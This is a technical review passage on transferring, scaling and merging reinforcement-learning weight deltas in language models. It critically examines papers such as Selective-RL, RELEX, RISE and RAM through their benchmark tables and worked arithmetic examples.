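Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, ran several of the controls that the earlier study lacks. They wanted to improve vision-language models, which take images as well as text, by using text-only models trained with RL on mathematics. A common method moves the recipient's language weights a small way towards the donor's. Let V be the recipient, R the donor after RL, and B the checkpoint where the donor's RL began. Then

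R − V = (B − V) + (R − B)

The first term, B − V, contains every difference between the donor and the recipient that existed before RL, and the second is the RL delta. The paper's main recipient was Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and its donor began as Qwen3-8B-Base, so B − V points towards a base model and away from the recipient's chat and image training.

Ji and colleagues gave each term its own scale and tested the terms separately. Their method, Selective-RL, keeps only the strongest singular direction of the RL delta in each weight matrix and rescales it to the norm of the whole delta. In a typical matrix, that direction held 18% of the squared norm, so the method multiplied it by about 2.4. The table shows accuracy on two visual math benchmarks. Every added term has a scale of 0.05, which they chose on separate validation questions.

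| Added to Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | MathVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 42.0 |
| Pre-RL difference only | 74.7 | 41.5 |
| Full RL delta only | 76.1 | 44.5 |
| Pre-RL difference + full RL delta | 76.7 | 45.3 |
| Strongest direction only, stretched | 79.2 | 50.2 |
| Pre-RL difference + strongest direction, stretched | 81.0 | 52.0 |
| Pre-RL difference + strongest direction, original length | 75.2 | 42.6 |
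| Pre-RL difference + full delta, with the same stretch per matrix | 77.6 | 46.5 |
| Pre-RL difference + random direction (mean of ten) | 74.1 | 40.9 |
| Pre-RL difference + weakest direction, stretched | 73.1 | 39.6 |

The pre-RL difference lowered both scores when added alone, so the improvement comes from the RL delta or from its combination with that difference. On MathVista, the pre-RL difference lowered the score by 0.3 points alone but raised it by 1.8 points when the stretched direction was also present. The weight identity is exact, but the effects on accuracy don't add up in the same way, so no single number describes how much of the gain the RL delta caused.

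The benefit depends on both the direction and how much it is stretched in each matrix. Random directions of the same length made the recipient worse, so size alone does not explain the benefit. The weakest direction did even worse, which is unsurprising if much of it is rounding error from the saved checkpoints. The strongest direction at its original length scored 75.2%, below the full delta's 76.7%, so it must be stretched to do better. Stretching the full delta by the same factors reached only 77.6%, and stretching the strongest direction by a single factor across all matrices reached 78.5% at best.

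Raising the scale didn't help the full delta. With both terms at the same scale, its MathVista score peaked at scale 0.05, fell below the unmodified recipient's at scale 0.2, and was 61.0% at scale 1. The stretched direction's score also peaked at scale 0.05 but was still 75.2% at scale 1.

Formatting explains less here than it might in Zbeeb and colleagues' work. Ji and colleagues examined the 83 MathVista questions that Selective-RL answered correctly and the full-update model got wrong. On 18 of them, the full-update model repeated itself, ran out of space or gave an unreadable answer. On the other 65, it made ordinary mistakes in reasoning or in reading the image.

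Rounding may be a complication, because Ji and colleagues used bfloat16 for all their models. At scale 0.05, a change to a weight survives rounding only if it was originally at least ten times the gap between adjacent bfloat16 values, assuming the recipient's weight is about the same size and nothing else is added to it. Many changes from a short RL run are smaller than that. Stretching one direction produces a different pattern of large and small changes, so some of its advantage could come from which changes survived rounding. The paper doesn't report how many saved weights differed from the recipient's.

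### A puzzling test of the wrong reference checkpoint

Ji and colleagues also replaced B with an earlier checkpoint. On MathVista, Selective-RL fell from 81.0% to 77.8%, and the full update fell from 76.7% to 75.6%. They take this as support for using the exact checkpoint where RL began.

The second of those drops should be impossible if they replaced B in both terms. Calling the earlier checkpoint B′ and the shared scale λ,

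V + λ(B′ − V) + λ(R − B′) = V + λ(R − V)

B′ cancels in the full update, so changing the reference would not change the resulting model. The most likely explanation is that the paper changed the reference only in the RL term. That would add λ(B − B′), which counts some earlier training as RL. The test would then show that this contamination does harm. But the paper doesn't name the earlier checkpoint, which is hard to guess because the Qwen donor's RL began from a base model.

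### How widely the gains hold

Selective-RL beat the full update in 12 of 15 comparisons across three recipients and five tests. The Qwen recipient gained between 3.7 and 8.6 points on all five tests. LLaVA-NeXT-LLaMA3-8B gained 2.4 to 3.4 points on four tests and lost 0.2 on MMStar, a general test of image understanding. Idefics2-8B gained 1.4 to 1.8 points on three tests, lost 0.33 on MathVision and lost 0.07 on MMStar. Each Idefics2 loss amounts to one question, so both are close to ties. The decline in gains from one recipient to the next is more informative. Ji and colleagues chose the scale on the Qwen model and kept it for the other two, so it may suit them less well.

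The main Qwen result held up across three random seeds for the donor's training, with an advantage over the full update of 4.0 to 4.3 points on MathVista.

### Recovering the donor's skill is a different measurement

The middle column of the next table shows results on MATH, a set of competition problems, after adding a shortened RL delta back to the donor's own starting checkpoint. The right column shows results after adding the same kind of delta, along with the pre-RL difference, to the Qwen recipient. Ji and colleagues scaled every shortened delta up to full length.

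| Directions kept per matrix | Donor rebuilt: MATH | Recipient: MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 74.7 |
| 1 | 75.8 | 81.0 |
| 2 | 75.4 | 80.7 |
| 4 | 76.0 | 80.3 |
| 8 | 75.6 | 79.5 |
| 16 | not given | 78.3 |
| All | 76.2 | 76.7 |

One direction recovers 13.8 of the 14.2 points that RL gave the donor, or 97%. Keeping more of the delta barely changes the donor's score. The complete delta scores highest on the donor, as it must if it rebuilds the trained model exactly, but lowest of all the versions on the recipient. Someone who used donor recovery to decide how much of the delta to keep would have kept all of it and lost 4.3 points on MathVista.

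The two measurements differ because the same weight change has different effects in different models. The gradient determines the change's first-order effect, and it depends on the surrounding weights and the input. A direction that made no difference to the donor's text answers can disturb a model whose weights have since adapted to images. Donor recovery shows that a piece of the delta is sufficient in the model where RL produced it, but showing that the piece is useful in the recipient requires a test on the recipient.

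The fall in the right column doesn't prove that the extra directions are harmful, though. All the shortened deltas have the same total length, so keeping more directions means stretching the strongest one less, which may cause some of the decline.

### Which checkpoint to subtract

The reference has to be the checkpoint where the relevant stage of training began, and a model's name often doesn't reveal which one that was. For example, Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B* began as a variant of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Subtracting the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B would attribute the differences between the mathematics model and the general one to the reasoning data. The developers also changed a setting for how the model encodes word positions so that it could read longer texts, and a weight delta omits this change because the setting is not a weight.

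Comparing checkpoints needs more care when a model has had several rounds of training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports scores for the checkpoints between DeepSeek's base model and R1. A small round of SFT produced Dev1, and RL on reasoning then produced Dev2. SFT on a broader mix produced Dev3, and a final round of RL on reasoning and general tasks produced R1.

Subtracting Dev1 from Dev2, or Dev3 from R1, would give an RL delta, but the two deltas would capture very different changes. Between Dev1 and Dev2, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 59.0% to 74.0%, while AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers, rose from 50.1% to 55.8%. Between Dev3 and R1, AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8% while AlpacaEval rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, so the second delta would be a poor reasoning vector even though it came from RL.

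### Reasoning vectors from distilled models

Reasoning vectors made without RL often come from distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's answers. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models by fine-tuning smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs, without running RL on them. DeepSeek fine-tuned the Qwen versions on about 800,000 samples it had curated with R1.

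*ReasonAny* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines its reasoning vector as a reasoning model minus its base, and mainly uses R1-Distill models. It concludes that reasoning sits mostly in weights with small gradients, where small changes have little effect on the model's error. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 83.2% on GSM8K after receiving only the 10% of the vector's entries with the smallest gradients. The paper treats this as restoring the model's reasoning, but Qwen reports 85.4% for the same base model with four worked examples in the prompt, so some of what was restored may be the habit of answering in the expected form. The finding also concerns an SFT delta and may not hold for an RL delta.

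*Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) still describes the whole difference between a reasoning model and its base as encoding reasoning skills. But its method aims to keep the model's reasoning while removing its long-windedness, and the difference contains both. *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025) also subtracts a pre-trained model from a post-trained one, so its vector includes everything that changed in post-training.

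In a distilled model, SFT made the weight changes, using answers from a teacher trained with RL. Ji and colleagues compared RL and SFT deltas on their Qwen recipient. It scored 76.7% on MathVista with the full RL delta, 77.1% with a full SFT delta, and 77.6% with a full delta from offline distillation, which trains on answers a teacher has already written. A successful transfer of a whole reasoning vector is therefore not evidence that RL produced it. When they kept only the strongest direction in each matrix, the RL delta scored highest, at 81.0%, compared with 78.8% for distillation and 78.0% for SFT.

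## Does an RL delta act in proportion to its scale?

Scaling an RL delta up or down often changes behaviour in the expected direction, but the size of the change is rarely proportional to the scale, and a large enough scale breaks the model. Three claims about this are easy to confuse:

- Straight paths: during RL training, each weight moves in a straight line.
- Proportional effects: the model's behaviour changes in proportion to the scale of the delta.
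- Additivity: two deltas added together have the sum of their separate effects.

Most of the published evidence is for straight paths, which imply neither proportional effects nor additivity.

### A network with two weights

A minimal two-layer network multiplies its input x by a weight u and then by a weight v:

y = v·u·x

With u = v = 1 and x = 1, the output is 1. Raising either u or v alone by 0.5 adds 0.5 to the output. Raising both gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which adds 1.25 instead of 1. Lowering both gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which takes away only 0.75.

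Now suppose training raises both weights steadily, so that each equals 1 + 0.5t at time t. Both weights move in perfectly straight lines, but the output does not:

y = (1 + 0.5t)² = 1 + t + 0.25t²

The same formula gives the output of applying the finished delta at scale t. Doubling the scale from 1 to 2 raises the gain from 1.25 to 3. Subtracting the delta lowers the output to 0 at scale −2, but subtracting more raises it again, and at scale −4 it is back at 1, its value with unchanged weights.

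Proportional effects don't guarantee additivity either. If only u changes, the output is 1 + 0.5s at scale s, so the change in output is exactly proportional to s. The same is true of v. The extra 0.25 appears only when both change, because the two weights are multiplied together. A first-order expansion omits this term. Measuring it takes four models: one with both changes, two with one change each, and one with neither.

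interaction = 2.25 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.25

If the effects were additive, the result would be zero.

### Small errors compound over long answers

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its final answer, and one bad token can ruin the rest. Suppose a scaled delta adds a 0.1% chance per token of a fatal error, independently at each token. The share of 2,000-token answers that stay intact is

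0.999^2000 = 13.5%

For 200-token answers, the share is 81.9%. A control task with short answers can therefore miss damage that ruins long ones.

Compounding also makes the relation between scale and accuracy nonlinear. Even if the extra risk per token is exactly proportional to the scale, halving the scale leaves 36.8% of the 2,000-token answers intact, and doubling it leaves 1.8%. Models sometimes correct their mistakes, which makes the decline less steep, but they seldom recover from errors such as endless repetition.

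### How straight is the path of RL training?

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, fitted a straight line to each weight's path across saved checkpoints in twelve RL runs. The runs used three RL algorithms and models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. All the checkpoints in a run come from one stage of RL, so the paths reflect only RL training.

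R² measures the fit as the share of a weight's variation over training that the line accounts for. The median R² was between 0.73 and 0.87 in every RL run, compared with 0.43 in an SFT run. The comparison is loose because the SFT run used a different starting model, a different dataset, and a learning rate 1,000 times that of most of the RL runs.

A random walk with no trend has an average R² of about 0.44, so the SFT weights look trendless, while the RL weights do seem to drift. But a weight that changes only once, halfway through training, has an R² of 0.75. If the checkpoints were in bfloat16, some of the apparently straight paths could be single jumps between neighbouring values.

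Wang and colleagues attribute the straight paths to noise. RLVR gives every token in an answer the same credit, so most of each update is noise, and only the most common patterns of success keep moving the weights in the same direction. They found a correlation below 0.03 between individual gradients and the overall direction. They also added noise to SFT by randomly flipping the sign of the loss on some tokens, which raised the median R² from 0.43 to 0.58. The increase supports their explanation, though it closes less than half of the gap to the RL runs.

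They then tested whether outputs change steadily too. They had the starting model write answers to competition problems, then measured the log-probability each later checkpoint assigned to every token of those answers. The median R² over training was 0.73 to 0.84. Because the text was fixed, this test doesn't measure how mistakes compound when a model continues from its own output.

R² is also poor at detecting curvature. In the two-weight network, a straight line fits the output between t = 0 and t = 1 with an R² of 0.997. At t = 4, the same line predicts 5.96, but the network outputs 9.

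Wang and colleagues derive the equivalent formula for a layer of a real model. If the layer's weights W and its input x both change steadily, its output at time t is

W₀x₀ + (ΔW·x₀ + W₀·Δx)t + (ΔW·Δx)t²

In the layer examined, the t² term stayed small throughout training. But a t² term that is 3% of the linear term at the end of training would be 30% of it at scale 10.

### Predicting later checkpoints from early ones

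Extrapolating a delta is a harder test of proportionality than fitting a line to existing results. Wang and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model from DeepScaleR, an open RL project, and scaled up the delta from its first 300 training steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose until the scale reached about 3, equivalent to step 900, and then fell. They attribute the fall to small errors in the estimated direction, which scaling multiplies, but curvature in the model's response would produce the same rise and fall.

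The paper's remedy is periodic re-grounding, which alternates ordinary RL with jumps along the most recent direction of travel. The RL steps use fresh rewards to correct the model and re-estimate the direction before errors build up. With 20 RL steps before each 100-step jump, the model passed 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 RL steps, while ordinary RL took 1,100, which is the 6.1-fold speedup in the paper's abstract. To reach 40%, a schedule of 100 RL steps and 100-step jumps needed 900 RL steps, a speedup of only 1.6-fold. If the delta's effect stayed proportional at any scale, one long jump would be enough without re-grounding.

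In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) extrapolated further with a method called RELEX. They trained three Qwen models with GRPO on MATH for 500 steps and saved every checkpoint, so their deltas are also pure RL. For each weight matrix, RELEX finds the single direction that best describes all the early deltas, fits a straight line to the distance travelled along it, and extends that line. This direction is a whole update, which can have full rank as a matrix, unlike the single singular direction that Ji and colleagues kept.

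RELEX used the first 75 training steps to predict the two smaller models at step 500, and the first 100 to predict the largest. The predicted models scored 71.6%, 85.6% and 87.4% on MATH, while the models trained for all 500 steps scored 71.5%, 85.5% and 88.5%.

Even in this successful extrapolation, accuracy did not grow in proportion to the distance moved. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 48.2% before RL. The model RELEX predicted for step 100 scored 67.8%, and the one for step 500 scored 71.6%. Moving about five times as far along the same direction raised the gain only from 19.6 points to 23.4.

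Wei and colleagues also compared extrapolating the weights from two checkpoints with extrapolating the token scores. If the token scores changed in proportion to the weights, both methods would produce the same model at the same scale. Extrapolating the weights gave results 3.6 to 5.5 points higher on MATH, which suggests that the token scores no longer changed in proportion to the weights.

The next table shows MATH accuracy when RELEX extrapolated beyond the original 500 steps.

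| Model | Before RL | Steps observed | Predicted step 500 | Step 750 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 50 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 125 | 70.9 | 71.7 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0 | 50 | 84.1 | 82.5 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0 | 125 | 83.7 | 73.8 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9 | 50 | 84.7 | 57.4 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9 | 125 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 85.6 |

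When RELEX extrapolates from only 50 steps, all three models in the table score lower at step 1,000 than at step 500, and the 8B model ends 51 points below its pre-RL score. The paper's abstract nevertheless gives extrapolation from 50 steps to 1,000 as an example of continued improvement.

Observing more steps helped the 8B model but hurt the 4B model. A noisy estimate of a fixed direction doesn't easily explain this on its own, because more data should improve the estimate. More likely, the path curves during training, or the model responds nonlinearly to the delta.

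### The usable range of scales varies widely

The RISE training method teaches a model to imitate an extrapolated version of itself. *RISE* (Li, Yavuz and Joty, 2026) tested the assumption behind it on GRPO runs of two Qwen3 models, again using pure RL deltas. One direction accounted for 68.2% of the variance along the path, compared with 100% for a perfectly straight path. Three directions accounted for about 87%.

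These figures should also be compared with those for a random walk. If every training step went in an independent random direction, a single direction would still account for 8/π², or about 81%, of the variance in the deltas measured from the starting weights, given very many weights. Progress along that direction would fit a straight line with an R² of 0.96. So the 68.2% is weak evidence of a steady drift, and so is the R² above 0.98 that Wei and colleagues report for progress along their main direction. Their successful extrapolations are better evidence, because there is no reason to expect that extending a random walk would improve a model.

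Li and colleagues also scaled the deltas of Qwen3-1.7B directly and measured the change in AIME 2024 accuracy. At step 50, a scale of 2 raised accuracy by 7.3 points. At step 100, the same scale lowered it by 15 points, and at step 200 even a scale of 1.5 lowered it by 7.7. Scales up to 1.2 never reduced accuracy, and gains continued up to a scale of about 1.3.

If the weights had moved in a straight line at constant speed, doubling the step-100 delta would have reproduced the step-200 model. The step-200 model worked normally, but doubling the delta severely damaged the model, so the weights must have changed direction or slowed down.

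Li and colleagues explain the shrinking range by idealising training as a straight path to a best possible model. If training has covered a fraction p of the path, scaling the delta brings the weights closer to the best model only at scales between 1 and 2/p − 1. The upper limit is 3 when training is halfway there and 1.5 when it is 80% of the way. This explains why a scale that helps early in training can do harm later, though the path is only approximately straight.

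Modest extrapolation also did little by itself. When Li and colleagues used the extrapolated weights directly at each round of training, average mathematics accuracy rose from 60.0% to 60.3% on the 8B model and from 45.4% to 45.6% on the 1.7B model. RISE used the extrapolated model as a teacher and gained more, up to 2.7 and 4.8 points respectively.

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) found a wider usable range for the difference between two RL runs. They trained programming models from the same SFT checkpoint on the same tasks, but with different rewards. The loosest reward used only tests with small inputs, which slow programs can pass, while the strictest used every test. Because the runs share a checkpoint, the SFT part cancels, and the difference is one RL delta minus another.

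Zheng and colleagues tested points along the line through the two models, with the looser-reward model at 0 and the stricter-reward model at 1, on hard programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench. From −0.5 to 1.5, steadily fewer programs ran out of time or memory, but more gave wrong answers, so the share of problems solved barely changed. The trade-off continued smoothly beyond both trained models.

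Which problems the models could solve changed a lot with the scale, even though the solve rate stayed flat. Across the whole line, 24.4% of the hard problems were solvable at every point, 28.5% at none, and 47.2% only at some. Judging by the solve rate alone, the scale would have seemed hardly to matter.

At more extreme scales, the models increasingly ran out of tokens before producing a readable program, and the solve rate fell. The 7B model had a narrower usable range than the 32B model, and at scales below −1 these format errors dominated the 7B model's results.

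None of these experiments tests additivity. Wang et al., Wei et al. and Li et al. each extended the path of a single run. Zheng et al. combined two RL deltas, but only with scales that sum to 1, so never with both at full scale.

### Reasoning can switch on abruptly

*The Thinking Spectrum* (Lan, Zheng et al., 2025) mixed the weights of Qwen3's Instruct model, which tends to answer directly, and its Thinking model, which reasons at length first. The two models were post-trained separately, so the difference between them is not a pure RL delta. It is also large, at 7.9% of the Instruct model's weight norm for the 4B pair and 3.8% for the 30B pair, compared with about 0.6% for two successful merges of ordinary fine-tuned models.

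As the Thinking model's share of the mix grew, accuracy and answer length changed slowly up to about 0.6, then rose sharply between 0.6 and 0.7. Lan and colleagues retested that interval in steps of 0.01, running each test 20 times. For the 30B pair, most of the gain on AIME 2024 came between 0.60 and 0.63, and most of the gain on AIME 2025 between 0.61 and 0.65. On HMMT, a harder mathematics tournament, accuracy began to improve significantly only around 0.69.

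Compounding errors could explain why the harder tests improved later. A problem that takes 10 correct steps reaches 50% accuracy when each step succeeds 93.3% of the time, while one that takes 40 needs 98.3%. If reliability per step rises smoothly with the mix, the longer problem still reaches 50% at a higher mix.

*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect of mixing the same 4B pair as smooth and monotonic. In its results, average accuracy over five mathematics tests looks smooth, but the share of answers containing an explicit reasoning passage changes much faster.

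| Thinking model's share | Average accuracy | Answers with a reasoning passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 81.0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 85.3% | 64% |
| 0.7 | 89.9% | 100% |
| 1 | 88.2% | 100% |

Averaging tests that improve at different points smooths out the jumps, and widely spaced mixes can miss a narrow one.

A linear change in token scores is enough to cause such a switch. Suppose the model chooses between a token that opens a reasoning passage and one that begins a direct answer, and the reasoning token's score minus the other's is 20(λ − 0.5), where λ is the Thinking model's share. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives the reasoning token a probability of 1.8% at λ = 0.3, 50% at 0.5 and 98.2% at 0.7. The chosen token then affects the rest of the answer.

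Accuracy can fall even as answers get longer. Yang and colleagues also mixed Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose reasoning comes from SFT rather than RL. Between shares of 0.3 and 0.5, the average AIME 2024 answer grew from 3,459 tokens to 15,330, while accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%. At 0.7, accuracy was 36.7%.

These switches come from deltas that include SFT, so they don't establish that a pure RL delta would produce them too. Ruling out such a switch for a pure RL delta would require closely spaced scales, separate scores for each test and a count of how many answers contain a reasoning passage. Zbeeb and colleagues reported only scales of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 for the GSM8K reasoning vector, so their sweep could easily have missed a jump as narrow as the one in the Qwen3 mixes.

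## How does merging weaken or cancel RL deltas?

Merging can weaken an RL delta by averaging it with models that left the same weights unchanged, which is called signal dilution. It can also cancel a change when another delta moves the same weight in the opposite direction, which is called a sign conflict. A larger scaling factor undoes dilution but doesn't resolve sign conflicts.

### Why people merge RL specialists

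Developers who want one model with several skills can train it on all the tasks together, or train a specialist for each task and merge them. Joint training with SFT only requires pooling the tasks' datasets, but with RL the model has to produce fresh answers in every environment throughout training, and some environments are much slower than others.

The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), on an agent that operates computers through their screens, calls joint RL across all its environments unstable and too expensive. The agent's developers instead ran RL separately for web browsing, games and other domains, starting each run from the same SFT checkpoint. They then took a weighted average of the specialists' parameters and report that the merged model did almost as well as the best specialist in each domain.

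*Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) reports that mixing domains in one RL run often made training less efficient and results worse, because typical answers differ so much between domains. The model's developers merged separate specialists for science and mathematics, code, and tool use. They then ran another stage of RL, so the finished model's scores don't show what the merge alone preserved.

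Joint RL is expensive but possible. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single RLVR stage covering mathematics, code, search, safety and many other environments. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also describes joint training, with a separate stage for software engineering tasks because their answers take so long to generate. Merging may still be the only option for people who have the released checkpoints but not the environments.

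### Averaging and summing

Suppose deltas A, B and C change five weights as shown below, in arbitrary units. The right-hand columns show the change each merging method makes to the base model.

| Weight | A | B | C | Average | Sum | TIES | DARE, then average (one draw) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6 | 0 | 0 | +2 | +6 | +6 | +4 |
| 2 | 0 | +6 | −3 | +1 | +3 | +6 | +4 |
| 3 | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 | +9 | +3 | +4 |
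| 4 | −3 | +3 | +3 | +1 | +3 | +3 | +2 |
| 5 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +0.33 | +1 | 0 | +0.67 |

Averaging dilutes A's change to weight 1 from 6 to 2, although neither of the other deltas has the opposite sign. Rounding to bfloat16 may then erase changes that were already small. All three deltas are the same on weight 3, so averaging preserves the full change. The deltas have conflicting signs on weights 2 and 4, and on weight 4 the merged model moves in the opposite direction from A.

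A plain sum keeps A's full change to weight 1, but it moves weight 3 three times as far as any single model did. It also leaves the sign conflicts in place.

Every entry in the sum is three times the corresponding entry in the average, so the two merged models lie on the same line from the base, one at scale 1 and the other at scale 1/3. Choosing the smaller scale causes the dilution. But weight 1 needs a scale of 1 and weight 3 needs a scale of 1/3, and ordinary task arithmetic uses the same scale for both.

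### TIES drops the losing side of a conflict

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, treat each weight separately, in three steps:

1. Trim: keep only the largest changes in each delta, typically the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign: add up the remaining changes to each weight and take the sign of the total.
3. Merge: average only the changes with that sign, ignoring zeros, and multiply the result by a scale.

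The TIES column shows the result of keeping the three largest changes in each delta and using a scale of 1. Trimming removes B's small change to weight 5. On weight 2, B's +6 outweighs C's −3, so the result is +6. On weight 4, B and C together outweigh A, which has the opposite sign, so A's change is dropped.

TIES doesn't dilute A's change to weight 1, because its average ignores zeros. When changes to a weight conflict in sign, TIES keeps the changes with one sign and discards the rest, which can remove a change that one of the models needed. Conflicts become more common as people merge more models. If signs were independent, two deltas that both change a weight would agree half the time, and three would all agree a quarter of the time.

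The original evidence for TIES comes from supervised deltas. Across eleven tasks, Yadav and colleagues found that keeping only the largest 20% of values in each delta preserved its model's performance. The *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that TIES lost much less performance than linear averaging when merging RL specialists for web navigation, mobile navigation and locating items on a screen. The merged model still scored below the specialists on some tasks.

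### DARE keeps the average change the same

DARE, from Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, prepares each delta before merging. It sets each entry to zero with probability p and divides the surviving entries by 1 − p. For an entry δ,

expected value = p × 0 + (1 − p) × δ/(1 − p) = δ

The DARE column uses p = 0.5, so DARE doubles the changes that it keeps. In this draw, it keeps A's changes to weights 1 and 3, B's to 2 and 5, and C's to 3 and 4. Weight 1 becomes 12/3 = 4, but another draw might drop A's change and leave it at zero. The mean over many draws is 2, the same as with ordinary averaging, so DARE doesn't correct dilution by itself. This draw also happens to remove both sign conflicts.

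DARE also adds noise. The standard deviation of each entry is √(p/(1 − p)) times its size, or three times its size at p = 0.9. Much of this noise averages out because a hidden unit sums the effects of many weights. If n changed weights had equal effects in the same direction, the noise in their total at p = 0.9 would be 3/√n of the signal, or about 5% for 3,500 weights and 28% for 112. Deltas that change few weights may therefore tolerate less dropping.

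Yu and colleagues found that DARE could remove 90% or even 99% of the entries in SFT deltas with little loss in performance. That result doesn't show that RL deltas are equally redundant.

### Three RL agents from one base

Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* that dilution is the main reason these methods do poorly on RL models. They used three public agents, all trained with RL from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. CURE writes code, ToolRL calls software tools, and MemAgent answers questions about long documents.

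| Agent | Share of all weights changed | Share of those changes unique to this agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (CURE) | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| Tool use (ToolRL) | 46.2% | 40.8% |
| Memory (MemAgent) | 54.3% | 47.5% |

A change is unique if neither other agent changed that weight. These figures use the cut-off of 0.00001, which can miss real changes to small weights. Two of the agents changed far more weights than many RL models do, and *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes them as closer to SFT models in this respect.

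To test whether unique changes matter, Yuan and colleagues added only the unique part of each delta to the base model. Each part substantially improved performance on its own agent's tasks and did almost no harm to performance on the other agents' tasks. When they cut the unique changes to a third of their size, as averaging three models would, most of the benefit disappeared.

This shows that the unique changes are useful and that their size matters. It doesn't show that they matter more than shared changes, because the experiment didn't make the same cut to the shared part or to an equally large random selection of changes. The experiment also tested each unique part without the rest of its delta, so it doesn't measure how much a complete delta loses when only its unique part shrinks.

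### RAM treats unique and shared changes differently

Yuan and colleagues' Reinforced Agent Merging (RAM) counts how many agents changed each weight. If none did, the weight keeps its base value. If one did, RAM keeps that agent's change at full size. If two or more did, RAM averages only those agents' changes.

A variant called RAM+ also enlarges the unique changes, to compensate for what each agent loses when its shared changes are averaged. For agent t, it multiplies them by

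λₜ = 1 + r × min(ρₜ, α), where ρₜ = shared changes / unique changes

The numbers r and α control the strength of the correction and its upper limit. The formula assumes that every changed weight contributes equally to the agent's skill. If averaging destroys a fraction r of the shared contribution, the unique changes must grow by r × ρₜ to replace it.

On the five example weights, RAM gives +6, +1.5, +3, +1 and +1. It restores A's change to weight 1 and B's change to weight 5 in full. With the paper's settings of r = 0.1 and α = 2, RAM+ raises these two changes to +7.2 and +1.2. Neither version resolves the sign conflicts on weights 2 and 4.

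### Results against the baselines and specialists

The main results cover twelve measures, four for each skill, and the table gives each skill's average. Here "task arithmetic" means adding the deltas with one shared scale. Fisher merging averages the models' parameters, weighting each one by an estimate of how much changing it affects that model's output.

| Model | Coding | Tool use | Memory | All twelve |
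|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.3 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 48.7 |
| Coding agent | 40.7 | 52.3 | 55.0 | 49.4 |
| Tool agent | 35.5 | 73.6 | 53.3 | 54.2 |
| Memory agent | 40.8 | 53.6 | 78.9 | 57.8 |
| Fisher merging | 40.6 | 58.9 | 57.2 | 52.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 42.1 | 61.6 | 71.1 | 58.3 |
| TIES | 41.5 | 62.4 | 76.2 | 60.0 |
| DARE + TIES | 37.6 | 74.0 | 75.8 | 62.5 |
| DARE + task arithmetic | 41.2 | 73.6 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
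| RAM | 41.9 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 64.8 |
| RAM+ | 42.8 | 77.1 | 79.7 | 66.5 |

RAM+ has the highest average for every skill, above even the matching specialist. But the coding scores are weak evidence of whether the coding delta survived, because the memory agent alone does just as well on these measures.

Some of the differences also amount to very few questions. Scores on one tool-use test move in steps of 4.17 points, which implies that the test has only 24 questions. RAM+ scores 70.83% on it in the main results and 66.67% in the appendix, a difference of one question.

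The appendix contains a broader set of measures, and on these the specialists come out ahead in all three areas.

| Model | Coding, 16 measures | Tool use, 13 measures | Memory, 13 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 41.1 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| Matching specialist | 50.9 | 77.7 | 78.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 48.5 | 72.9 | 66.9 |
| TIES | 49.2 | 72.7 | 71.6 |
| DARE + task arithmetic | 49.3 | 76.5 | 73.9 |
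| DARE + TIES | 48.2 | 76.9 | 75.2 |
| RAM | 49.6 | 77.5 | 76.1 |
| RAM+ | 49.0 | 77.5 | 77.6 |

RAM still beats the older methods here, but it leads by only 0.3 points in coding, where RAM+ falls behind TIES and one version of DARE. Whether merging surpasses the specialists therefore depends on which measures are included, but the improvement over task arithmetic in tool use and memory holds on both sets.

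Yuan and colleagues report similar results for three agents built on Llama-3.2-3B, but RAM hurt instruction following there. On IFEval, which tests this ability, RAM lowered the looser of two instruction-level scores by 2.5 points and RAM+ by 3.7, compared with 1.1 for task arithmetic and 11.2 for TIES. On the Qwen model, RAM raised the score by 1.4 points and RAM+ didn't change it.

### Dilution explains little about the coding agent

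The coding agent changed the fewest weights, 3.2% of the model's total, but 93.7% of those were also changed by at least one other agent. Only the remaining 6.3%, about 0.2% of the model's weights, would be averaged solely with models that left them alone.

If the three agents had changed weights at random, independently of each other, about 25% of the coding agent's changes would have been unique:

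(1 − 0.462) × (1 − 0.543) = 24.6%

The real figure is far lower, so the agents tend to change the same weights. As with other RL runs from the same base model, this overlap is weak evidence that they learned the same thing.

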